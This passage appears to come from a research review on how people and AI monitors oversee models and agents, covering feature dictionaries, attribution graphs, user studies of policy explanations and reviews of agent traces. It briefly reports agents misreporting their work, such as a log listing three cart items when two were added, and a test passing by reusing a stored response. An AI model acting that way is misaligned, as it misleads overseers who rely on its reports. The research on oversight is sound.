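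On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features, this design produced many more valid parent-child pairs than the other designs, while splitting and absorption stayed close to Matryoshka levels. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 percent of the time, so they seem to divide up the parent's cases. In one example, a general feature splits into company names and other uses, and then into finer groups.

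An overseer could expand one branch of such a tree without expanding the rest, which the single depth setting in CAPS does not allow. But if a parent is wrongly inactive, all its children are inactive too, so an error at the coarse level removes the detail that might have revealed it. Cao and colleagues also report many features that never activate and some pairs that still fail their check.

Specific features can disappear as well as general ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for this opposite case, in which a feature for fruit replaces features for apple, banana and pear, and works out when the replacement is advantageous. Suppose k members of a family are active at once. Each member consists of a shared direction of length 1 and its own part of length α, and each active feature adds a penalty of λ.

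| Features used | Reconstruction error | Cost of active features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each active member | 0 | λk | λk |
| One for the whole family | α²k | λ | α²k + λ |

The family feature is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k ÷ (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.31 for five. Training therefore favours the coarse feature when the members differ little, when many are active together, or when active features are heavily penalised.

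In 30 settings with simulated data, the predicted threshold was off by at most 5.3 percent. Autoencoders trained on such data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, and in the other four they kept a mixture of family and member features.

The evidence from a real language model is less direct. In Pythia-160m, families of words followed the predicted order, with correlations of about 0.6 in one layer and 0.9 in another. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different measure, but it turned out to depend mostly on family size. They then devised this one and settled its definition before testing it on new families.

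The threshold matters to anyone who reads a dictionary as a list of what a model can distinguish. A model may represent apples and pears differently even if the dictionary has only an entry for "fruit", because the missing detail can result from the penalty λ chosen for the autoencoder.

### Grouping the nodes of a graph by hand

Features show what is active but not how one leads to another. An attribution graph traces a single output back towards the input. Its nodes are mostly features that were active in that run, and each arrow represents an estimate of how much one node contributed to another or to the chosen token. Even a short text can produce far more nodes than a person can follow, so researchers drop the weak ones and group related ones by hand under a shared label.

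Grouping features makes the graph smaller but can hide influences that cancel. Suppose a group labelled "disk is full" contains three features, whose influences on an agent's decision to delete files are +4, +1 and −4. Adding them gives the group a single arrow of +1, which looks unimportant. An overseer who saw only the grouped graph could not tell that the group's influence would rise to +5 in a situation where the −4 feature was inactive.

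Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave part of the activations unreconstructed. The graph can show this remainder as error nodes, which have connections but no interpretable meaning. One measure of how much the graph leaves unexplained is the share of influence on the output that passes through these nodes. If 70 of 100 units of influence follow paths that use only labelled features and the other 30 pass through error nodes, the graph leaves 30 percent unexplained. Better labels or groupings don't reduce that figure, and any nodes the researcher dropped add to it.

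Another way to measure what a graph leaves out is to run only the parts it includes. Mueller and colleagues score a circuit C against the full network N like this:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model favours one answer over another, and ∅ is the network with every part disabled. If m is 5 for the full network, 1 with everything disabled and 4 for the circuit, then f = 3/4, so the circuit reproduces three quarters of the effect.

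A circuit that leaves out the parts working against an answer can score above 1, because it favours that answer more strongly than the full network does. If the aim is to explain the network, such a score is no better than 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore report both the average of f over circuits of many sizes and its average distance from 1. A circuit with f = 1.2 raises the first average but contributes a distance of 0.2 to the second.

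Averaging over circuit sizes keeps researchers from favoring a method by reporting its score at one convenient size. The tested circuits range from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. But the average weights all sizes from 0 to 100 percent equally, so circuits with more than half of the connections get half of the weight, and circuits with 1 percent or less get only a hundredth. A person could hope to read only those smallest circuits, so an overseer would learn more from the score at one readable size.

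Small circuits can do surprisingly well on a narrow task. Asiaee tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Each test ran the model on an altered sentence, but with the activations of a few attention heads, the parts that move information between words, copied from its run on the original. Copying three of the model's 144 heads restored 96.4 percent of its preference for the right name. Copying 13 restored 97.2 percent, so the ten extra heads made little difference to that preference. The result doesn't show what the three heads compute, or that the model would fail without them.

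Some evidence suggests that groups are a better unit than single features. When Zhang and colleagues added the direction shared by a family of features to the activations of Pythia-160m, the model became more likely to produce the family's general word. Subtracting it made the word less likely, and random directions had no such effect. But the direction of a single member worked as well as the shared one, so the researchers attribute the effect to the family as a whole. A graph that singled out one feature as the cause would have been too precise.

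The choice of groups still needs checking, as the time feature with "Republican" and "Democrat" under it shows. A grouped graph is a proposed algorithm, so researchers can test it by swapping activations between runs. If a group is labelled "the disk is full", copying its activations from a run with a full disk into a run with an empty one should make the agent behave as if the disk were full. Removing the group should weaken that behaviour when the disk is full. A graph that passes both tests still describes only one run, and the model may reach the same decision differently when the wording changes.

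## Experiments on how well people judge policies from descriptions

A description can match a policy closely and still not help the person reading it. To test this, researchers ask people to use a description to predict what an agent will do, say which of two agents is better, or decide whether a policy is safe to use. The researchers can check these answers against the agent's behavior. Many also ask people how confident they are and which description they prefer, but confidence and preference often don't match accuracy.

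### Deciding whether rules are good enough

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people a task much like that of an official who has to approve a policy. They had to decide whether a set of rules would always lead to a win in a simple game of capture the flag. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, which never moved. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. Participants saw a map and a set of rules, then chose one of three answers:

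- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- The rules are invalid, because some plans that follow them lose.

For example, suppose the rules require the team to reach the flag within 20 steps and bring it home within 40, but don't mention the red agents. Many plans that follow these rules win, but a plan that runs into a red agent on the way home may also follow the rules, so the third answer is right.

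Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 questions right, or 45 percent. Random guessing would have given 33 percent, and answering "valid" every time would have given about 50 percent, because half of the rule sets were valid.

Participants answered "valid" much more often than "invalid", both for valid rules and for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. An overseer with this habit would tend to approve policies that can fail.

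Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees, and the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only problem. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with another formal language, in which trained computer scientists resorted to everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real-world things. Translating rules into English could encourage the same mistake.

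Rule complexity had no significant effect either, although people tended to do slightly worse on more complex rules. This is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because the rules had just 17 to 49 symbols and the longer ones were different rules, not more detailed versions of the shorter ones.

On average, people were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

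Many researchers have nevertheless claimed that such rules are easy to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three of them cited relevant social science, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

People do better when they check only one run. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers who knew a related logic whether a particular run obeyed a rule. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in nearly every group of questions. The exception was a group in which the run broke the rule, so even trained people seem to find violations harder to recognise.

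### Practice and feedback

In a second paper, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red agent. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

Two groups had to draw paths before they answered. Calling the rules valid required three paths that followed the rules and won, while calling them invalid required one path that followed the rules and lost. For one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rules. A third group could answer without having to draw.

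| Group | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Participants took roughly twice as long with drawing, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The overall score of 65 percent isn't comparable with the earlier 45 percent, because guessing between two answers is right half the time. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. Each participant had only one session, so longer training might still help.

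Three winning paths are poor evidence that every path wins. If 90 percent of the permitted paths win, three chosen at random will all win 73 percent of the time. When the rules were invalid, participants' wrong answers were more likely than their right ones to include paths that followed the rules. Those who answered wrongly but followed the rules could apply them correctly but had not found the exception.

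One participant had a better approach. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and asked whether the rules could stop it. This is a search for a counterexample, like the one that Clarke and colleagues automated for computer chips. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could find borderline cases and show them to the person checking the rules. Overseers would then not have to think of every exception themselves, although someone would still have to test whether this improves their decisions.

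### Choosing which moments to show

An agent may take thousands of steps, so a video summary can show only a few. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested how much the choice of steps matters. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one received the game's usual points, one received points only for special "power pills", and one received an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each summary had five short clips from 10,000 recorded steps.

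Some of the 133 participants saw clips chosen at random, which mostly show common situations. Others saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a program that picks moments when the choice of action matters most and avoids repeating similar ones. The second group was significantly better at identifying which objects mattered to each agent. Among people who saw plain clips, those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selection were also better at choosing the stronger of two agents.

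About half of the participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's action. The maps made no significant difference, although people who had both the maps and the selected clips tended to describe the agents' strategies better in their own words. One participant didn't know whether it was better for an agent to look around the whole board or focus on a small area. A saliency map shows where the agent's information comes from, but the viewer has to work out how the agent uses it.

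Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with bar charts. They trained agents to predict the future reward from each source separately. For a driving agent, the sources were going faster, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. The charts showed these predictions at a few moments in the agent's behavior, and participants had to work out what each agent valued most.

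The bars significantly improved accuracy for both the 127 people who judged driving agents and the 159 who judged Pac-Man agents. Selected moments helped only with Pac-Man, and adding them to the bars brought no significant overall gain. They may have helped in harder cases, such as a driving agent whose priorities were fairly close because it earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw the bars for selected moments judged this agent correctly 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people shown them for random moments, but the margins of error overlap.

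The test favoured the bars, because they come close to showing the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have suited the bars too well. The bars might help less if people had to predict the agent's next move. Like ATA, the bars require control over the agent's training.

A related problem is deciding whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. A program then proposed a new policy that agreed with more of their corrections but could be worse overall. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and the third on a board where the two policies' scores differed most.

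People judged the updates most accurately when they saw the board with the largest difference, especially when the new policy was worse. Seeing that board helped them overcome the assumption that their own feedback had improved the agent. All three groups saw the same number of runs, so their accuracy differed because of the choice of board, not the amount of information. However, the program needed a scoring formula to find that board, and it could use such a formula to calculate which policy was better. The method would therefore be most useful to overseers if it worked without one.

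Viewers of a short summary have to fill in the gaps, and they may do so in different ways, so the same summary can be adequate for one overseer and mislead another. Some may assume that an agent will act as it did in the most similar situation they saw. Others may infer its goal and predict from that. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) built summaries for each way of reasoning and tested them on programs that imitated both kinds of viewer. In a grid world and a simulator of HIV treatment, the programs correctly predicted the agent's behavior in 67 to 100 percent of nine test situations when the summary suited their way of reasoning, but in only 11 to 33 percent when it suited the other.

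### The same policy in different formats

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) described one policy for driving on a motorway in four formats with the same content: a decision tree, plain text, simplified text and program code. Each of the 231 participants saw one format. They watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the description and then with it.

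People given the decision tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than those given plain text, and about 1.3 more than those given simplified text, though all three descriptions had the same content. The simplified text did relatively better among people with little computing experience, so the best format may depend on the reader.

This appears to conflict with Siu and colleagues' finding that trees were no better than text. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. Predicting the car's next move requires following only one path through the tree, with at most three questions, while deciding whether a set of rules can ever fail requires considering every path.

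Another way to shorten a description is to leave out what the reader already knows. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) had participants memorise a simple policy that a character called Alice followed in a maze. Participants then used decision trees to predict another agent's moves. A complete tree always gave the agent's action. A contrastive tree gave the action only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise showed "same as Alice".

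Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten. The table shows how often people predicted the right move:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Accuracy with complete tree | Accuracy with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% |

None of these differences in accuracy was significant. When the contrastive tree was large, people were faster with the complete tree, whether it was large or small. They also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. When the contrastive tree was the smaller one, there was no significant difference in speed or perceived difficulty. The effort of recalling Alice's policy may have cancelled out the benefit of a tree half the size.

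Contrastive descriptions could still be useful when a complete description is too large to read, a case that Narayanan and colleagues did not test. They also excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing the practice questions, a high failure rate given that researchers often call decision trees easy to interpret. The results therefore apply mainly to people who can read such trees.

### Changing the amount of detail

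Few experiments change only the level of abstraction. Siu and colleagues changed the rules along with their complexity, and Narayanan and colleagues used different policies for different combinations of tree size, so we can't tell from their results what happens when the same policy is described more coarsely.

*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot with nine people. Participants watched an agent play an Atari game, then had to find the matching recording among six. In one version, they saw six complete animations. In the other, a program grouped similar moments and showed one representative image for each group, arranged on a map and a timeline.

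Accuracy, confidence and perceived difficulty did not differ significantly between the two versions. Takagi and colleagues consider them comparable, but nine people are too few to establish this. A difference in any one game would have been significant only if at least five more of the nine had answered correctly with one version than with the other. The versions also differed in layout. People could compare still images at their own pace but had to wait for animations to repeat. One participant complained about having to make a "mental leap" because so many frames were missing.

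Hierarchical explanations describe a decision in stages, from general to specific. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a robot that talks with groups. At each turn, the robot chooses whether to address one person or everyone and whether to start a topic or respond to one, then picks a specific type of remark, such as a question or an answer. A hierarchical explanation includes these stages, while a flat one gives only the final choice.

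Neither type of explanation helped the 20 participants predict the robot's behaviour better than no explanation did. The researchers point out that several remarks may be reasonable at any moment, which would make the task hard with any description. The two types of explanation also came from different models, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of detail.

In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) argue that a robot should fit its explanations to the level of detail its human teammate wants. They found that hierarchical explanations improved task performance and reduced mental effort. Lower effort would help an overseer who has to act quickly. But Tambwekar and Gombolay's results suggest that the level of detail people want may not be the one that helps them most.

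Human factors researchers often describe a person's grasp of a system in terms of situational awareness, which has three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) applies this idea to a person working with a robot. It compares giving the person no explanation, a short phrase about what the robot is doing, or a decision tree with the active path highlighted. The phrase comes from the end of the highlighted path, so the tree adds the reasons for the action and the possible alternatives.

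Explaining a policy with either a phrase or a tree is a fairly direct way to vary detail, although it also changes the format. The phrase might be enough for noticing what the robot is doing, while understanding why would require the tree. Hurley and colleagues argue that approving a policy requires a strong ability to predict its behaviour, which makes approval the most demanding case. Tambwekar and Gombolay note that explanations have improved situational awareness in earlier work, but an improvement over no explanation doesn't show how detailed the explanation should be.

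A popular rule of thumb is that a moderate amount of detail helps most. The study of CAPS graphs of different sizes gives this some support, but the other experiments on policies neither confirm nor refute it. Research on other kinds of AI may not settle the question either. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, found that most experiments used simple models and that too few tested explanations of complex ones, including reinforcement learning agents, on non-experts. Many of the experiments concern single predictions, such as a person's income, so readers don't have to predict what an agent will do over many steps.

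What counts as moderate also depends on the task. None of these experiments let participants change the level of abstraction themselves. Takagi and colleagues' participants could zoom in on the map, but this only enlarged the images and didn't change the groups. The experiments therefore offer no direct evidence for or against giving overseers that control.

### Preference and accuracy

What people prefer is a poor guide to what helps them judge a policy:

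| Experiment | Effect on accuracy | Preferences and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | No significant difference between formats | People tended to prefer text |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Decision tree better than either kind of text | Simplified text rated more useful than the tree |
| Septon and colleagues, driving | Reward bars helped | No difference in confidence or satisfaction |
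| Huber and colleagues | Selected clips helped | Selected clips more satisfying |
| Nigro and colleagues | No significant difference | Hierarchical explanations preferred 45 times, flat ones 23 times |
| Takagi and colleagues | No significant difference | Most people called the summary tool useful |

Huber and colleagues' experiment is the only one in which participants clearly preferred the explanations that made them more accurate. The conflict is sharpest in Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment, where participants rated simplified text above the tree but made worse predictions with it. A designer who followed those ratings would choose the text, and a tool that learned its level of detail from users' ratings could make the same mistake.

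Even people's preferences can depend on how researchers ask about them. Participants in Nigro and colleagues' study clearly favoured hierarchical explanations over flat ones when they saw both side by side. When they rated each type separately, average satisfaction was 3.59 for hierarchical explanations and 3.34 for flat ones, not a significant difference. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that people rated the hierarchical ones as more helpful.

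Some experiments measure only people's opinions of explanations. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), participants saw seven explanations for each of a robot's routes, rated how well they understood and trusted them, and chose their favourites. Such ratings can help a designer find wording that people will accept, but someone who has misunderstood a route may still give its explanation the top score.

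*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a design that tests separately whether people find a summary of an agent helpful and whether they can tell which agent it describes. Participants first compare written summaries with video summaries and say which they find more helpful. They then match summaries to three agents, one that pursues its goal, one that is short-sighted and one that acts at random.

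Researchers can also measure trust by giving people a decision with consequences. At the end of Solomon and colleagues' experiment, participants chose whether to play the next round themselves or let the agent play it, and their bonus depended on the score. They would earn less if they trusted a bad agent or didn't trust a good one. This choice is closer to an overseer's real decision than rating trust on a scale is.

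## Summaries and full traces of AI agents' work

The policies in those experiments mostly chose from a short list of actions. A language-model agent that fills a shopping cart or writes software may take hundreds of steps and produce text at each one. Its overseer usually gets a record of those steps, called a trace, and shorter versions of it. Many tools for viewing traces already let people move between levels of detail. Studies of these tools come closest to testing whether being able to change the level helps, but none compares reviewers who can change it with reviewers who cannot.

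### From the final answer to the raw log

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft tool whose agent works in a web browser. It offers most of the levels that overseers commonly get:

| Level | Where it comes from | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The agent writes it at the end | Guesses and assumptions behind the answer |
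| Plan | The agent drafts it before starting, and the user can edit it | Everything that turns out differently |
| Summary of a group of steps | It replaces the actions under one step of the plan | Failed attempts and small choices |
| Single action | The agent describes what it is doing and why | Options the agent did not try |
| Screenshots | A program captures the browser at regular intervals | Events between captures and text further down the page |

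All of these except the screenshots are mostly the agent's own account. A finer CAPS graph shows recorded behaviour in more detail, but an overseer who opens an agent's summary mostly gets more of the agent's account, which can be wrong at every level. In the first study, one participant added side dishes to a pizza order. The agent added only two items to the cart, but the log listed three, and the participant believed it.

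An agent writes its plan before doing the work, so a reviewer who reads only the plan cannot tell where the agent departed from it.

Developers often rely on the plan anyway. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they used several shortcuts:

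- They judged the work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summaries of changes.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language that they had not known a month earlier.

These shortcuts save a lot of reading. An agent that fixes one fault may also change other parts of the code, so a careful developer has to review everything again after each fix. Some developers did this for important systems, and one approved every line, but prototypes got much less scrutiny.

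The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it less risky to skip live monitoring.

### Three studies of one agent's traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants and the agent together got 16 of the 31 completed attempts wrong.

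Ten of the 16 errors came from the aquarium task. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed.

Participants found the text, plans and screenshots long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result and opened the details only if something seemed odd.

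For the second study, the researchers made three shorter views by hand. All of them linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links from underlined phrases.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made.

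Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted that reply as correct for some tasks.

| View | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

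People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it can show that an agent visited a price list without showing that it misread a price. The specification highlights what the agent assumed or failed to find, which a list of actions tends to leave out. But the specification took longer to use, and some participants felt lost without the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

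The difference between 39 and 65 percent is only six judgements (9 of 23 against 15 of 23). Each view also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find.

Participants wanted an overview with details on request, which interface designers call progressive disclosure. For the third study, the researchers therefore built an interface around the specification and linked it to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking a requirement's icons took the user to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

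| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

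Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but the averages in the paper imply that they found 13 of 24 errors with each interface. The small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected when they used the standard trace.

The new interface also made people's confidence less informative. With the standard trace, average confidence was 5.05 when people accepted a correct answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was a useful warning that an answer might be wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so low confidence no longer served as a warning.

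Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace contained a claim to have met it, even a false one. A green tick could therefore make the agent's mistake more convincing.

### How little 12 people can establish

An effect size expresses a difference relative to how much results normally vary. The simplest version is

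d = difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation

When participants found an error, they took about 41 seconds less with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so Cohen's d is 0.67 in size. Small samples tend to exaggerate d, and Hedges' g corrects for this. Here the correction multiplies d by 0.97, so g is −0.65, negative because the time went down. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

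A medium effect in 12 people may still be due to chance. The confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. For accuracy, it runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study cannot show that the interface makes no difference. A study with a separate group for each interface would need almost 500 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18. Having each person use both interfaces would reduce that number, but it would still be far more than 12.

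The interval for the time saved in finding errors also includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. Some people may have missed two errors with the same interface, and their two ratings would probably be similar, so the interval is probably too narrow.

Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life.

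### Finding information and judging the work

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer results on an easier task. Its interface shows the same run as an activity feed, a timeline, a console with the agent's commands, and a debug log. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, how long each part took, and which files the agents produced. With this interface, they averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93 percent right, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an existing dashboard. One person scored 50 percent with the dashboard, and without that score its average would be about 84 percent.

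Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, so the improvement probably came from how AgentGUI arranged it. But the questions tested only whether people could find facts in a trace. A reviewer might quickly find how long an agent spent on a test without realising that the agent had run the wrong one.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied that harder judgement in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, a fault the required checks did not detect. Participants could read and edit all of the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent, so they had the finest level of detail available.

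In the billing task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome:

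| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, for a total of 28, or 39 percent. By the paper's own counts, in about half of the tasks participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed a defect. In five others, they had the evidence but misread it. The paper nevertheless concludes that participants never produced such evidence.

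Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had dealt with a defect, as it was with the formal rules in Siu and colleagues' experiment. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a defect in place. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before they started the other three. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may also have helped. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect.

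An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this result is more a reason for a larger study than a reliable finding.

The tasks were short, and some of the planted faults were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the billing task but only 8 percent in another. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how often developers miss real faults.

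### Choices the user never heard about

An agent may make a reasonable choice that its user would still want to know about, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis. If the summary omits the choice, the user has no reason to ask about it.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors can find such choices and point to the evidence. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

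- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a software project's documents. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text leaves open.
- In SilentSwap, they change five behaviours of a program in ways that its existing tests do not detect. The monitor has to find the changes.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real session with a coding agent, up to the point where the user objected to something. It has to identify the decision behind the objection.

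A typical FeedbackTrace decision is a clean-up that would delete data the user wanted to keep. Given the original trace, the eight models tested found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. Longer traces were harder. For three of the models, the average fell from 67 percent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 percent in the longest third. An AI monitor that reads a long trace for an overseer will therefore probably still miss a lot.

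Sun and colleagues also built a tool that reorganises the trace before the monitor reads it. The tool cuts the trace into small units, such as an agent's paragraph or a command with its result, and records where each came from. It then groups them by task into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied. The grouping follows fixed rules, so it cannot add anything that isn't in the trace. With the tool, all eight models found evidence more often, in 37 to 61 percent of sessions. In the longest third of sessions, the average gain for the same three models was about 11 percentage points.

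The researchers also added the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a connection test had passed by reusing a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex reported this problem and the key issues in the other four tasks to the user only when it had the tool. Five chosen cases cannot show how often Codex would miss a problem or raise a false alarm with the tool.

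FeedbackTrace takes its correct answers from users' objections, so it contains no decisions that users failed to notice, which are the ones an overseer most needs a monitor to catch. The benchmark also scores the monitors' findings, so it doesn't show whether people make better decisions after reading them.

### Linking each claim to its source

If every sentence in a summary links to its source, an overseer can check one claim without reading the whole trace. Deep-research agents, which search the web and write reports, already work this way. One component summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third writes the report with citations.

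In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured errors at each layer of three open-source systems by comparing each component's output with the material it had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if that material did not support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete. For extracts copied from a page, they checked whether the page supported them.

| Layer | Share with mistakes |
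|---|---|
| Summaries and extracts of one document | 0.9–14.9% |
| Summaries of several documents (one system) | 62.0% |
| Research notes | 46.6–70.8% |
| Text by the component that assembles the report | 16.8–92.5% |

In the best system's finished reports, the cited sources supported 58.7 percent of the claims that needed a citation. The figure was 28.5 percent for the next system and 7.1 percent for the worst.

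Many of the errors seem to arise from combining documents, but the systems also used different models for different jobs, so weaker models may account for part of the difference. A language model did the judging and agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76 percent of a sample of 50 sentences.

Errors can also pass undetected from lower components to higher ones. In one case, the component that reads web pages made up a claim, and the components above it repeated it. An overseer who compared the report with the internal notes would have found no discrepancy. Links in reports therefore have to lead to the original document, but some reports in one system cited internal notes instead.

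Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple remedies on the best system. Replacing the notes with extracts from the original pages raised the share of supported claims from 64.5 to 69.7 percent on a larger set of questions. Telling the system not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6 percent. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gains could be smaller or larger.

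These error rates come from reports about web pages, and the rates may be higher or lower for summaries of an agent's own actions. But the layers are similar, and a summary of many steps has to combine material in the same way. Until someone measures the rates for agent summaries, an overseer has more reason to trust a link to a single step or screenshot than a sentence that condenses twenty steps.

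Another option is to organise the trace by claim. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents DRIFT, a method that lists the claims an agent makes, where each first appears and which later steps reuse it. DRIFT then rates the evidence for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. In the aquarium task, a list like this could mark the child's ticket price as unsupported and identify the calculations that depended on it. An overseer could then start with the weakest claims, without having to choose between a short summary and the full trace.

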